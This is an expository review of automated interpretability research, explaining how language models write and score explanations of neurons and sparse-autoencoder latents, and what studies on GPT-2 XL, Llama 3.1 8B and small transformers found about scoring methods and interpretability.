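# How interpretable neurons and dictionary features are: what automated scoring at scale has found

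## Neurons, dictionary latents and how their explanations are scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain the parts of another. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It contains thousands or millions of small units, each of which takes a numerical value, called its activation, at every token (the word or piece of a word that the network reads in one step). To learn what a unit does, researchers used to collect the text that activates it and look for what the passages had in common. This is practical for a few dozen units but not for a million. In 2023 OpenAI published a way to automate the work with its model GPT-4. GPT-4 read passages that activated a unit in the older model GPT-2, wrote a short explanation of the unit, and then used that explanation to predict the unit's activations. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the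 higher the explanation scores.

Researchers have used explanation scores to compare neurons, which are part of the model, with latents, which come from a second network called a dictionary. They train the dictionary on the model's activations in the hope of finding cleaner units. Latents usually score higher, but how much that proves depends on the details of the scoring.

### Neurons and superposition

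Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. One part of a layer, attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard block as

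$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream vector, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the block's hidden layer, and each entry is one neuron. Many newer models use a gated block, in which a neuron's value is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

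One reason to expect single neurons to mean something is that the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of the hidden layer separately, which makes that layer's axes special. The residual stream's axes are not special, because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match gives an identical model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the hidden layer's special axes as an incentive for concepts to line up with neurons. This incentive doesn't guarantee that they will, and clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

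The leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small network trained to represent five input properties with only two numbers. When the properties were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

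A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once. If thousands of concept directions share a few hundred axes, with each axis corresponding to a neuron, then each neuron responds to many concepts and appears polysemantic.

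Superposition is still a hypothesis for full-sized language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for everything it represents, and that dictionaries can recover interpretable units when there is no superposition. A good score for a latent is therefore not evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

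If concepts are directions in activation space, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by rebuilding an activation vector $x$ from a few parts chosen out of many. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

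The first line is the encoder, which turns $x$ into a longer vector $z$ whose entries are the latents (many papers call them features). ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, so most latents are inactive on any given token. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, given by one column of $W_D$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus a constant. The third line is the loss that training minimises. It adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the total size of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

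Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but they penalize the latents' size instead because a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient-based training no signal. Training could lower this penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by shrinking the latents and enlarging the decoder columns to compensate, so designers usually fix each column's length at one. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

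A trained dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and target L0 values from 20 to 640. One widely studied family of SAEs, for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, has 131,000 latents per layer, with an average of 30 to 66 active per token, depending on the layer. Sparsity alone doesn't make a dictionary useful. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having one latent for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. Transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, also have a sparse middle layer but differ in their inputs or in what they predict.

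### From activations to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the scoring procedure. The researchers ran the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. They then gave an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each for every latent, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explanation changes considerably depending on whether such passages come from the strongest activations or from the whole range. One latent was active in passages about returning, retreating, circling back and regression, and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A second model, the scorer, received the explanation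 with other passages and had to predict the latent's activity in them. The scoring passages should be new, because otherwise an explanation can score well by describing incidental details of the examples used to write it.

What the scorer has to predict differs from test to test. For the simulation score, OpenAI's original measure, it predicts a strength for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $p_i$:

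$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(p_i - \mu_p)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each series. A perfect match gives 1 and an explanation with no bearing on the unit gives about 0, which is the chance level. Negative scores are possible.

Detection is a less demanding task, in which the scorer reads a whole passage and says whether it activates the unit. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a passage counts as activating if the latent is above zero at any token, and the score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues scored random explanations and got a median of 0.51, with the middle half between 0.45 and 0.58. Since about one random explanation in four scores 0.58 or higher, that score on a single latent is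 weak evidence that its explanation is right.

The chance level depends on the mix of passages. SAEBench uses a detection-style test with 14 passages per latent, ten of them random and four activating. A scorer that labels every passage non-activating gets about 0.71 on this test, so a score of 0.75 is barely better than that, although it would be a modest but real success on the balanced test.

In fuzzing, the scorer again answers yes or no, this time judging whether the right tokens in each passage are marked. Chance is again 0.5 when half the passages are marked correctly, and random explanations again had a median of 0.51. Fuzzing and detection can give very different scores for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose explanation was, roughly, verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits that description.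 It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because the explanation didn't specify which passages containing such a verb would activate the latent.

Cost strongly influences which test people use. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter model costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheaper version of simulation. They also had people rate 81 explanations. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

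Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the sort eval, which tests whether a unit is monosemantic, meaning about one thing, without using a written explanation. A language model receives the passages that most strongly activate unit A, those that most strongly activate unit B, and one further passage, and predicts which unit the further passage is more likely to activate. Chance accuracy is 0.5. A unit with several unrelated meanings scores badly if the further passage shows a meaning that its top examples lack. The score also depends on which two units are compared. A latent for cooking is easy to tell from a latent for computer code, but dictionaries also contain clusters of closely related latents that are much harder to separate.

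The other three tests grade an explanation of the unit, so they assess the unit itself only indirectly. A low score may mean that the unit is polysemantic, that the explainer missed the pattern or, as OpenAI noted, that the unit tracks a single concept for which people have no word. Scores also depend on the scoring model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B from the same explanations. None of the four tests measures how a unit affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation "activates on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

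### One explanation, several numbers

Suppose a scorer receives 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. It labels as activating 80 of the first group (hits) and 30 of the second (false alarms). The 80 hits and the 70 non-activating passages it labels correctly make 150 correct answers out of 200, a detection score of 0.75.

Half of that sample activates the unit, whereas Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose a unit fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the same scorer, with the same error rates, is run over a million passages. It catches 800 of the 1,000 activating passages, but it also flags 30% of the other 999,000, or 299,700. Only 800 of its 300,500 flags are correct, or about 1 in 376. Anyone who used the explanation to guess where the unit fires in ordinary text would be wrong nearly every time. Plain accuracy would be no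 better a measure on ordinary text, because an explanation that never predicted any activity would be right 99.9% of the time.

Precision is the share of an explanation's predicted activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the unit's real activity that the explanation covers. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate both with a neuron that fires for pets and six pictures of animals, three of which show dogs or cats. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. A balanced detection test is sensitive to both kinds of error, but it weighs false positives as if non-activating passages were no more common than activating ones.

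The same 200 answers also show why a simulation score of 0.3 and a detection score of 0.75 cannot be compared. Scoring the answers by correlation instead of accuracy, with yes as 1 and no as 0, gives 0.50 on the balanced sample but 0.03 on the million passages, with the same explanation and scorer. A real simulation score differs further because the scorer must also identify the right tokens and their relative strengths.

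Correcting for chance levels does not make scores from different methods comparable. For one latent, which responds to web addresses with query parameters, Paulo and colleagues found that the explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to see that the marked text was in a link, while simulation required it to work out which parts of the link the latent was active on. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and only 0.44 with detection scores.

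Simulation scores have their own base-rate problem, because researchers rarely compute them on ordinary text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that OpenAI used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation covers both "2000" and "2001", half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the error rarely lowers the score.

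Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect by adding random false labels to correct explanations until the number of positive labels had doubled, which should lower the correlation. It fell for 99.9% of units on evenly sampled data, but for only 60% with the top-and-random mix. Huang and colleagues took 300 of OpenAI's explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences built to expose both kinds of error. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50.

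## Scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large set of explanation scores in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the explanations. Most of the explanations scored poorly. This could mean that most neurons do nothing a short sentence can describe, or that GPT-4 failed to find the right sentence. Later work gives evidence for both, and also suggests that weak scoring models lowered the scores.

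### What GPT-4 read and predicted

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that the researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote its explanation from five such excerpts of 64 tokens each. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), each token was listed with its activation, after the researchers had set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. When a neuron was active on fewer than 20% of the tokens, GPT-4 received only the active ones, which avoided long lists of zeros.

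For the simulation score, GPT-4 predicted activations on the same scale. Each prediction was an average of the possible values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each. If it put half its probability on 0 and half on 4, the prediction was 2.

Bills and colleagues computed the score both on the mix of top and random excerpts described earlier, which they called top-and-random, and on five random excerpts alone. Random text is more representative of what a neuron does, but many neurons activate so rarely that five random excerpts contain almost no activity to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple explanation that holds across all text. The top-and-random score is less demanding because half of its excerpts show the neuron at its most active, as did the excerpts GPT-4 saw when it wrote the explanation.

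Correlation says nothing about whether the errors matter to the model, so the researchers checked it against a more expensive measure, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

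Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the series of predicted activations for neuron $n$, $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation, and $D$ is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than holding the neuron at its mean. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the correlation score approximated this measure reasonably well, so the researchers mostly used correlation. They also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which guarded against explanations that GPT-4 could use to predict activations but that people would find meaningless.

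### Most scores were low

The average score was 0.151, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare with their own results in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. In most layers, the most common score was close to zero. The score is a correlation, so its square is the largest share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for after rescaling. That share is about 2% for a score of 0.151 and 64% for a score of 0.8.

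OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues, using the released data, counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI interprets a score this high as meaning that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most strongly. It also says that most of these neurons are not very interesting. Its researchers found more unusual ones by hand, including neurons for similes and one that responds when a pattern breaks.

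Scores on random text alone were lower than the top-and-random scores. OpenAI's code repository, *Automated interpretability* (2023), links to a list of neurons that score well even on random text and suggests that they may be monosemantic. A good random-only score is better evidence of a single meaning than a good top-and-random score, because the explanation has to hold beyond the text that activates the neuron most strongly. Scores were also lower in later layers and for larger models.

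The data contain a small error. In August 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with a faster approximation of GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses where other models use ReLU. In GPT-2 small, the activations were off by a median of 0.009, and by 0.17 or more for one value in a thousand. OpenAI says the model behaves very similarly with either version. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain an average score of 0.15.

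### Attempts to raise the scores

Bills and colleagues varied almost every part of the procedure. Human contractors wrote explanations that scored higher than GPT-4's, so the low scores were at least partly due to GPT-4's explanations. Explanations improved slowly as the explainer models became more capable. Larger models were also better scorers, but none predicted activations from an explanation as well as people did.

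Revising the explanations also raised scores. GPT-4 proposed text that might contradict its explanation, the researchers ran that text through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the real activations. This helps when the top excerpts fit more than one explanation. If they are all about puppies, for example, only a test on text about older dogs will show whether the neuron responds to dogs in general or just to puppies.

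The researchers also compared GPT-4 with a lookup table that stored each neuron's average activation for every token. The table predicts activity from the current token alone, which is enough for a neuron that fires on the word "the". When an explanation predicts better than the table, the neuron must be responding to context, and the researchers found the simile neurons this way. In a variant, GPT-4 wrote its explanation from the tokens with the highest average activations in the table.

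Two experiments kept GPT-4 as the explainer but changed the units it explained. In one, OpenAI trained new models with different activation functions, and explanation scores rose. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the increase, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the neurons themselves and depends on how the network was built.

In the other experiment, the researchers searched GPT-2 XL itself for directions that could be explained better than single neurons. A direction in a layer is a weighted sum of that layer's neurons, and a single neuron is a direction with all the weight on that neuron. The researchers started with a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations. They then held those predictions fixed and adjusted the weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to them, and repeated the cycle with a new explanation each time.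 In layer 10, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons.

So GPT-4 could write high-scoring explanations, and predict activations from them, for directions in the same layer where it mostly failed with neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons themselves were part of the reason for their low scores. The size of the gap is less informative, because the search adjusted the directions, but not the neurons, to raise their scores. With thousands of weights to adjust, the search could move a direction toward almost any concept GPT-4 proposed, whether or not GPT-2 XL uses that concept. A fairer test needs units found from the model's activations without using explanation scores.

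### Errors in the best-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations with high scores and found many errors, which suggests that bad neurons aren't the only problem. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

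The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations clearly captured something about the neurons they described. But among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow can hide a real relationship. Even so, someone choosing among these top explanations would gain nothing by preferring one with a simulation score of 0.95 to one with 0.85.

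The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero as firing, although GPT-4 wrote the explanations from only the strongest activations. Some of the activity the explanations missed was probably weak activity they were never meant to describe.

The individual errors are more informative than the averages. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron fired on them mainly after the word "on", where it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook". GPT-4 explained another as responding to small or minor changes, but that neuron was just as active when the researchers substituted opposites such as "major" and "drastic". Both neurons may follow fairly simple rules that GPT-4 got wrong. The researchers read 100 explanations with recall errors, and opposites accounted for the errors in at least 6. In most of the errors, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated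 to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own. This would be expected if the neuron is polysemantic and the explanation covers only one of its meanings.

Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on pasta or mozzarella. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, leave less room for interpretation and had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

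Huang and colleagues also tested whether groups of neurons represent a concept better than single neurons. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of neurons with similar explanations, and its F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But a classifier trained on random neurons from the same layer improved faster, from 0.29 with one neuron to 0.69 with 16. With 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations helped very little, because enough information about the concept was available almost anywhere in the layer.

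Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons also influence the model's answers by copying activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built tasks like this for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they took the neurons whose explanations named that concept and ranked them by explanation score. They swapped the values of the top few percent, then those of larger and larger groups.

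Swapping these neurons changed the answers about as often as swapping random ones, except for numbers, where the explanations did somewhat better. A ranking that didn't use the explanations worked far better on every task. It was based on how active neurons were on the concept's words in the test prompts and how quiet they were on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. The ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts, but its results show that neurons with the right influence existed and that GPT-4's explanations mostly didn't identify them.

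The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because if hundreds of neurons carry the same information, changing one will have little effect even when its explanation is perfect.

### Trained explainers for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model than GPT-2 XL and about five times larger. Its neurons are gated, so Choi and colleagues described the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. One neuron, for example, activates most positively on text about the eastern United States and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest. A single explanation covering both sides could easily have looked muddled.

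Their main change was to write many explanations for each neuron and keep the best. They also marked only the strongly activating tokens, instead of listing a number beside every token, which broke up the text. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers trained it further on the best ones. The trained version then wrote 25 candidates for each side of every neuron in the model. To choose among them, the researchers trained a small scorer, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to predict activations from a description. The whole run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

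The top excerpts for one neuron in the model's last layer were in English, Russian and Italian, with no common subject. Four of the five candidate descriptions that Choi and colleagues print scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including one about technical information and official documentation. The fifth identified word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. A procedure that generated only one description would probably have marked this neuron as uninterpretable.

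On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers, could see the scores and revise, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. But the expert tried only three descriptions per neuron on average, while the model had 25 attempts, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than a person at describing neurons.

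The choice of scorer affected scores more than whether a human or a machine wrote the descriptions. When the researchers replaced their trained scorer with Llama 3.1 70B, prompted as Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for machine-written descriptions and from 0.55 to 0.34 for human-written ones. The trained scorer may be better at the task. It may also have learned patterns linking descriptions to activations that no human reader would see, a risk that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that pipeline choices also account for most of the variation in scores for dictionary latents.

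The 0.38 figure is therefore the better one to compare with GPT-2 XL. It is still two and a half times the earlier average of 0.151, but the better explainer accounts for only part of the increase. The model and the text were different, the neurons had a positive and a negative side, and the scoring set contained 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones, whereas Bills and colleagues had used equal numbers. When Choi and colleagues tried the old format, with a number beside each token, the scores were lower than with their own format but still above 0.151.

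The average score of the best description rose with the number of candidates per neuron, following a power law whose fitted curve levelled off at a ceiling. Training the explainer raised this ceiling, so the ceiling was partly due to the explainer. The untrained explainer needed about 150 candidates to match the trained one with 50. Nobody has shown how much further a better explainer could raise the ceiling, or how much of it is due to the neurons themselves.

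A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activations, and 0.38 for about 14%. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores formed two separate peaks, which suggests that the method works well for one group of neurons but not for another. The descriptions also cover mainly the strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker ones. Some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on text with no biblical content. Huang and colleagues had found the same kind of error in explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons from a simpler method.

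### Several explanations for one neuron

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, allowed several explanations per neuron, because a better explainer does not solve the problem of neurons with several meanings if it still writes only one explanation for each. GPT-4o first wrote a broad account of the neuron and split it into separate conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm grouped similar conditions, and GPT-4o then refined one explanation from each group for up to five rounds. In each round it wrote eight new versions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

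They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The Llama neurons averaged about five explanations each, and neurons in the other two models averaged a little over two. Refinement raised the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, to final averages between 0.39 and 0.66.

These scores don't show that several explanations are better than one, because the only numerical comparison is with the same method minus its refinement step, which also produces several explanations. The paper also defines the score so that each explanation is tested only on text that belongs to its own meaning, which is easier than predicting all of the neuron's activity.

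The number of explanations isn't a reliable count of unrelated meanings either. For one Llama neuron, an explainer in the style of Choi and colleagues gave a single description: the names of certain American cities, many with universities. Liu and colleagues list three meanings for the same neuron: the word "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and town names anywhere in the world. Each contains the one before it, so the neuron looks much less polysemantic than a count of three suggests. For another neuron, their method produced explanations about comment symbols, plus signs in records of code changes, and unfinished code. These are more distinct, although all concern programming.

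Runs that cover every neuron of a model are still uncommon, partly because of the cost. *Self-Ablating Transformers*, a 2025 study of models trained to switch off many of their own units, applied the Bills procedure to every neuron of only one of its models, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, and reports that this was because of limits on money and time. Other researchers have extended the method to new kinds of network. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the 0-to-10 scale but gives GPT-4o both images and text that activate a neuron.

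Researchers are also still testing ways to make neurons more useful, for example by keeping only their strongest activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that automatic descriptions of neurons still need improvement, and that work tracing how models compute their answers has neglected neurons as a baseline. Without that baseline, the paper argues, nobody knows how much sparse autoencoders add, and it recommends that every new dictionary method be compared with neurons.

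## The first comparisons of dictionary latents with neurons

OpenAI had found high-scoring directions in GPT-2 XL by adjusting them until they scored well. Sparse autoencoders are trained without explanations or scores, so their latents give a fairer test of whether a model contains units that are easier to explain than its neurons. Two groups ran such tests in 2023, one on a small open model and the other on a tiny model built for the purpose. Anthropic tested one of its commercial models in 2024. All three studies found that latents were easier to explain, and they led to much more research on dictionaries. But the first study mostly compared latents with something other than neurons, and none of the three made the neurons as sparse as the latents.

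### Pythia-70M: latents against other directions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers. The stream has 512 dimensions, and each dictionary in the main comparison had 1,024 latents. The researchers scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four other sets in the same space. These sets were the stream's own axes, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, PCA and ICA. PCA (principal component analysis) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA (independent component analysis) looks for directions along which the activations are least like a bell curve, for example because most values are small and a few are extreme.

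None of these four sets consists of neurons. The residual stream's axes, unlike neurons, have no special role in the model, and they were no more interpretable than random directions, so they are an easier baseline to beat than neurons.

The scoring followed OpenAI's top-and-random method. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and GPT-3.5 scored them because the method needs probabilities that OpenAI's public interface didn't return for GPT-4. The researchers skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts they searched, so the averages leave out the rarest latents. They don't say how they chose the 150 units.

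Latents scored far higher on average than all four alternatives in the early layers, but the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. Individual latents' scores varied widely. The first five latents of one layer, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.57 responded to the number 5 and also to some personal names. The one that scored −0.11 had the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit almost any verb.

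ICA did best among the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because it finds directions whose activations are usually near zero and occasionally very large. Across their dictionaries, units with this pattern scored slightly higher, with correlations of about 0.2. However, ICA converges slowly, and they ran it on only about 4 million activation vectors, while the dictionaries trained on between 5 and 50 million. The team accepts that ICA with more data might beat the version they tested, in a reply under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong. They add that ICA can't find more directions than the space has dimensions, and so has no way to learn rare concepts.

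That limit may matter less for explanation scores than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions. These reconstructed the activations less accurately than the larger dictionaries, but their latents scored about as well. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has separated more concepts than the model has dimensions, which undoing superposition would require.

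Sparsity is a more serious problem for the comparison. The researchers set negative activations of the axes and random directions to zero, but this still leaves a typical direction active on a large share of tokens. A latent is active only above a threshold learned in training, so it is inactive much more often. To test whether this explained the result, they built versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the $k$ most active directions on each token, with $k$ equal to the average number of active latents in a dictionary of 512. This closed only a small part of the gap. They did not make this adjustment for the axes or for neurons.

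*AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), an interim report from the same project, made the opposite adjustment by removing the learned thresholds from the latents. This made the latents active more often, but they still beat every alternative in the two places tested (one layer of the residual stream and one MLP layer). Together the results of the two adjustments are fairly good evidence that the dictionary had found better directions, and that the thresholds didn't account for all of its advantage.

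The interim report also found a flaw in the score. Many residual stream axes scored well on top and random excerpts taken together, but *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* shows that within a single excerpt their predicted and real activations had little or no correlation. These axes stayed high throughout a top excerpt and low throughout a random one. An explanation such as "legal documents" could therefore earn a good score by telling the two kinds of excerpt apart, without predicting which words activated the axis most. According to *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, latents beat every alternative on top excerpts and on random excerpts scored separately, but not on the two combined. The later paper used the combined score for its main result, which may therefore understate how much better the latents were than the axes.

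The top excerpts might have made latents look good, so Cunningham and colleagues also scored on random excerpts alone. All scores fell, as OpenAI's had, but latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. They argue that random-only scoring is unfair to latents, which fire more rarely than the alternatives.

An appendix compares the latents with neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries on the MLP hidden layers, with as many latents as neurons, and describe the outcome as a mixed success. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score. The early layers were an exception. People usually credit this paper as the first to show that latents are more interpretable than neurons, but its strongest results came from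 a part of the model that has no neurons.

### A one-layer transformer: latents against neurons in the same layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared dictionary latents directly with neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained dictionaries on those neurons' activations. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents and was trained on 8 billion activation vectors.

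One of the dictionary's latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. The researchers say they picked such examples because they were easy to check, so they ran three further tests on more typical units.

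In the first comparison, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated units without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The team had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only their strongest examples are shown, so they divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly across them. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. He could give up to 14 points: 3 for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

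The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval from a latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Ratings from a single author are weak evidence for most claims, but Jermyn didn't know whether he was rating a neuron or a latent, so his preferences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Before the comparison, the researchers had excluded 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired less than once in a million. Almost none of the very rare ones were interpretable. These 460 were only 11% of the dictionary, so including them would probably not have changed the median much. Such latents make up a larger share of other dictionaries. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, in comments published with the paper. A significant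 fraction of his latents were interpretable, but more than half of his dictionary was a cluster of very rare latents that nearly all detected the same direction, and he couldn't work out what that direction was.

The second test was automated. Claude 2 read 49 examples of a unit's activity, wrote an explanation, and then used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The examples came from all levels of activation. They also included random text and, to catch false predictions of activity, the tokens that most activate the unit, placed in other contexts where it might be inactive. The score was a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the real values. Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons.

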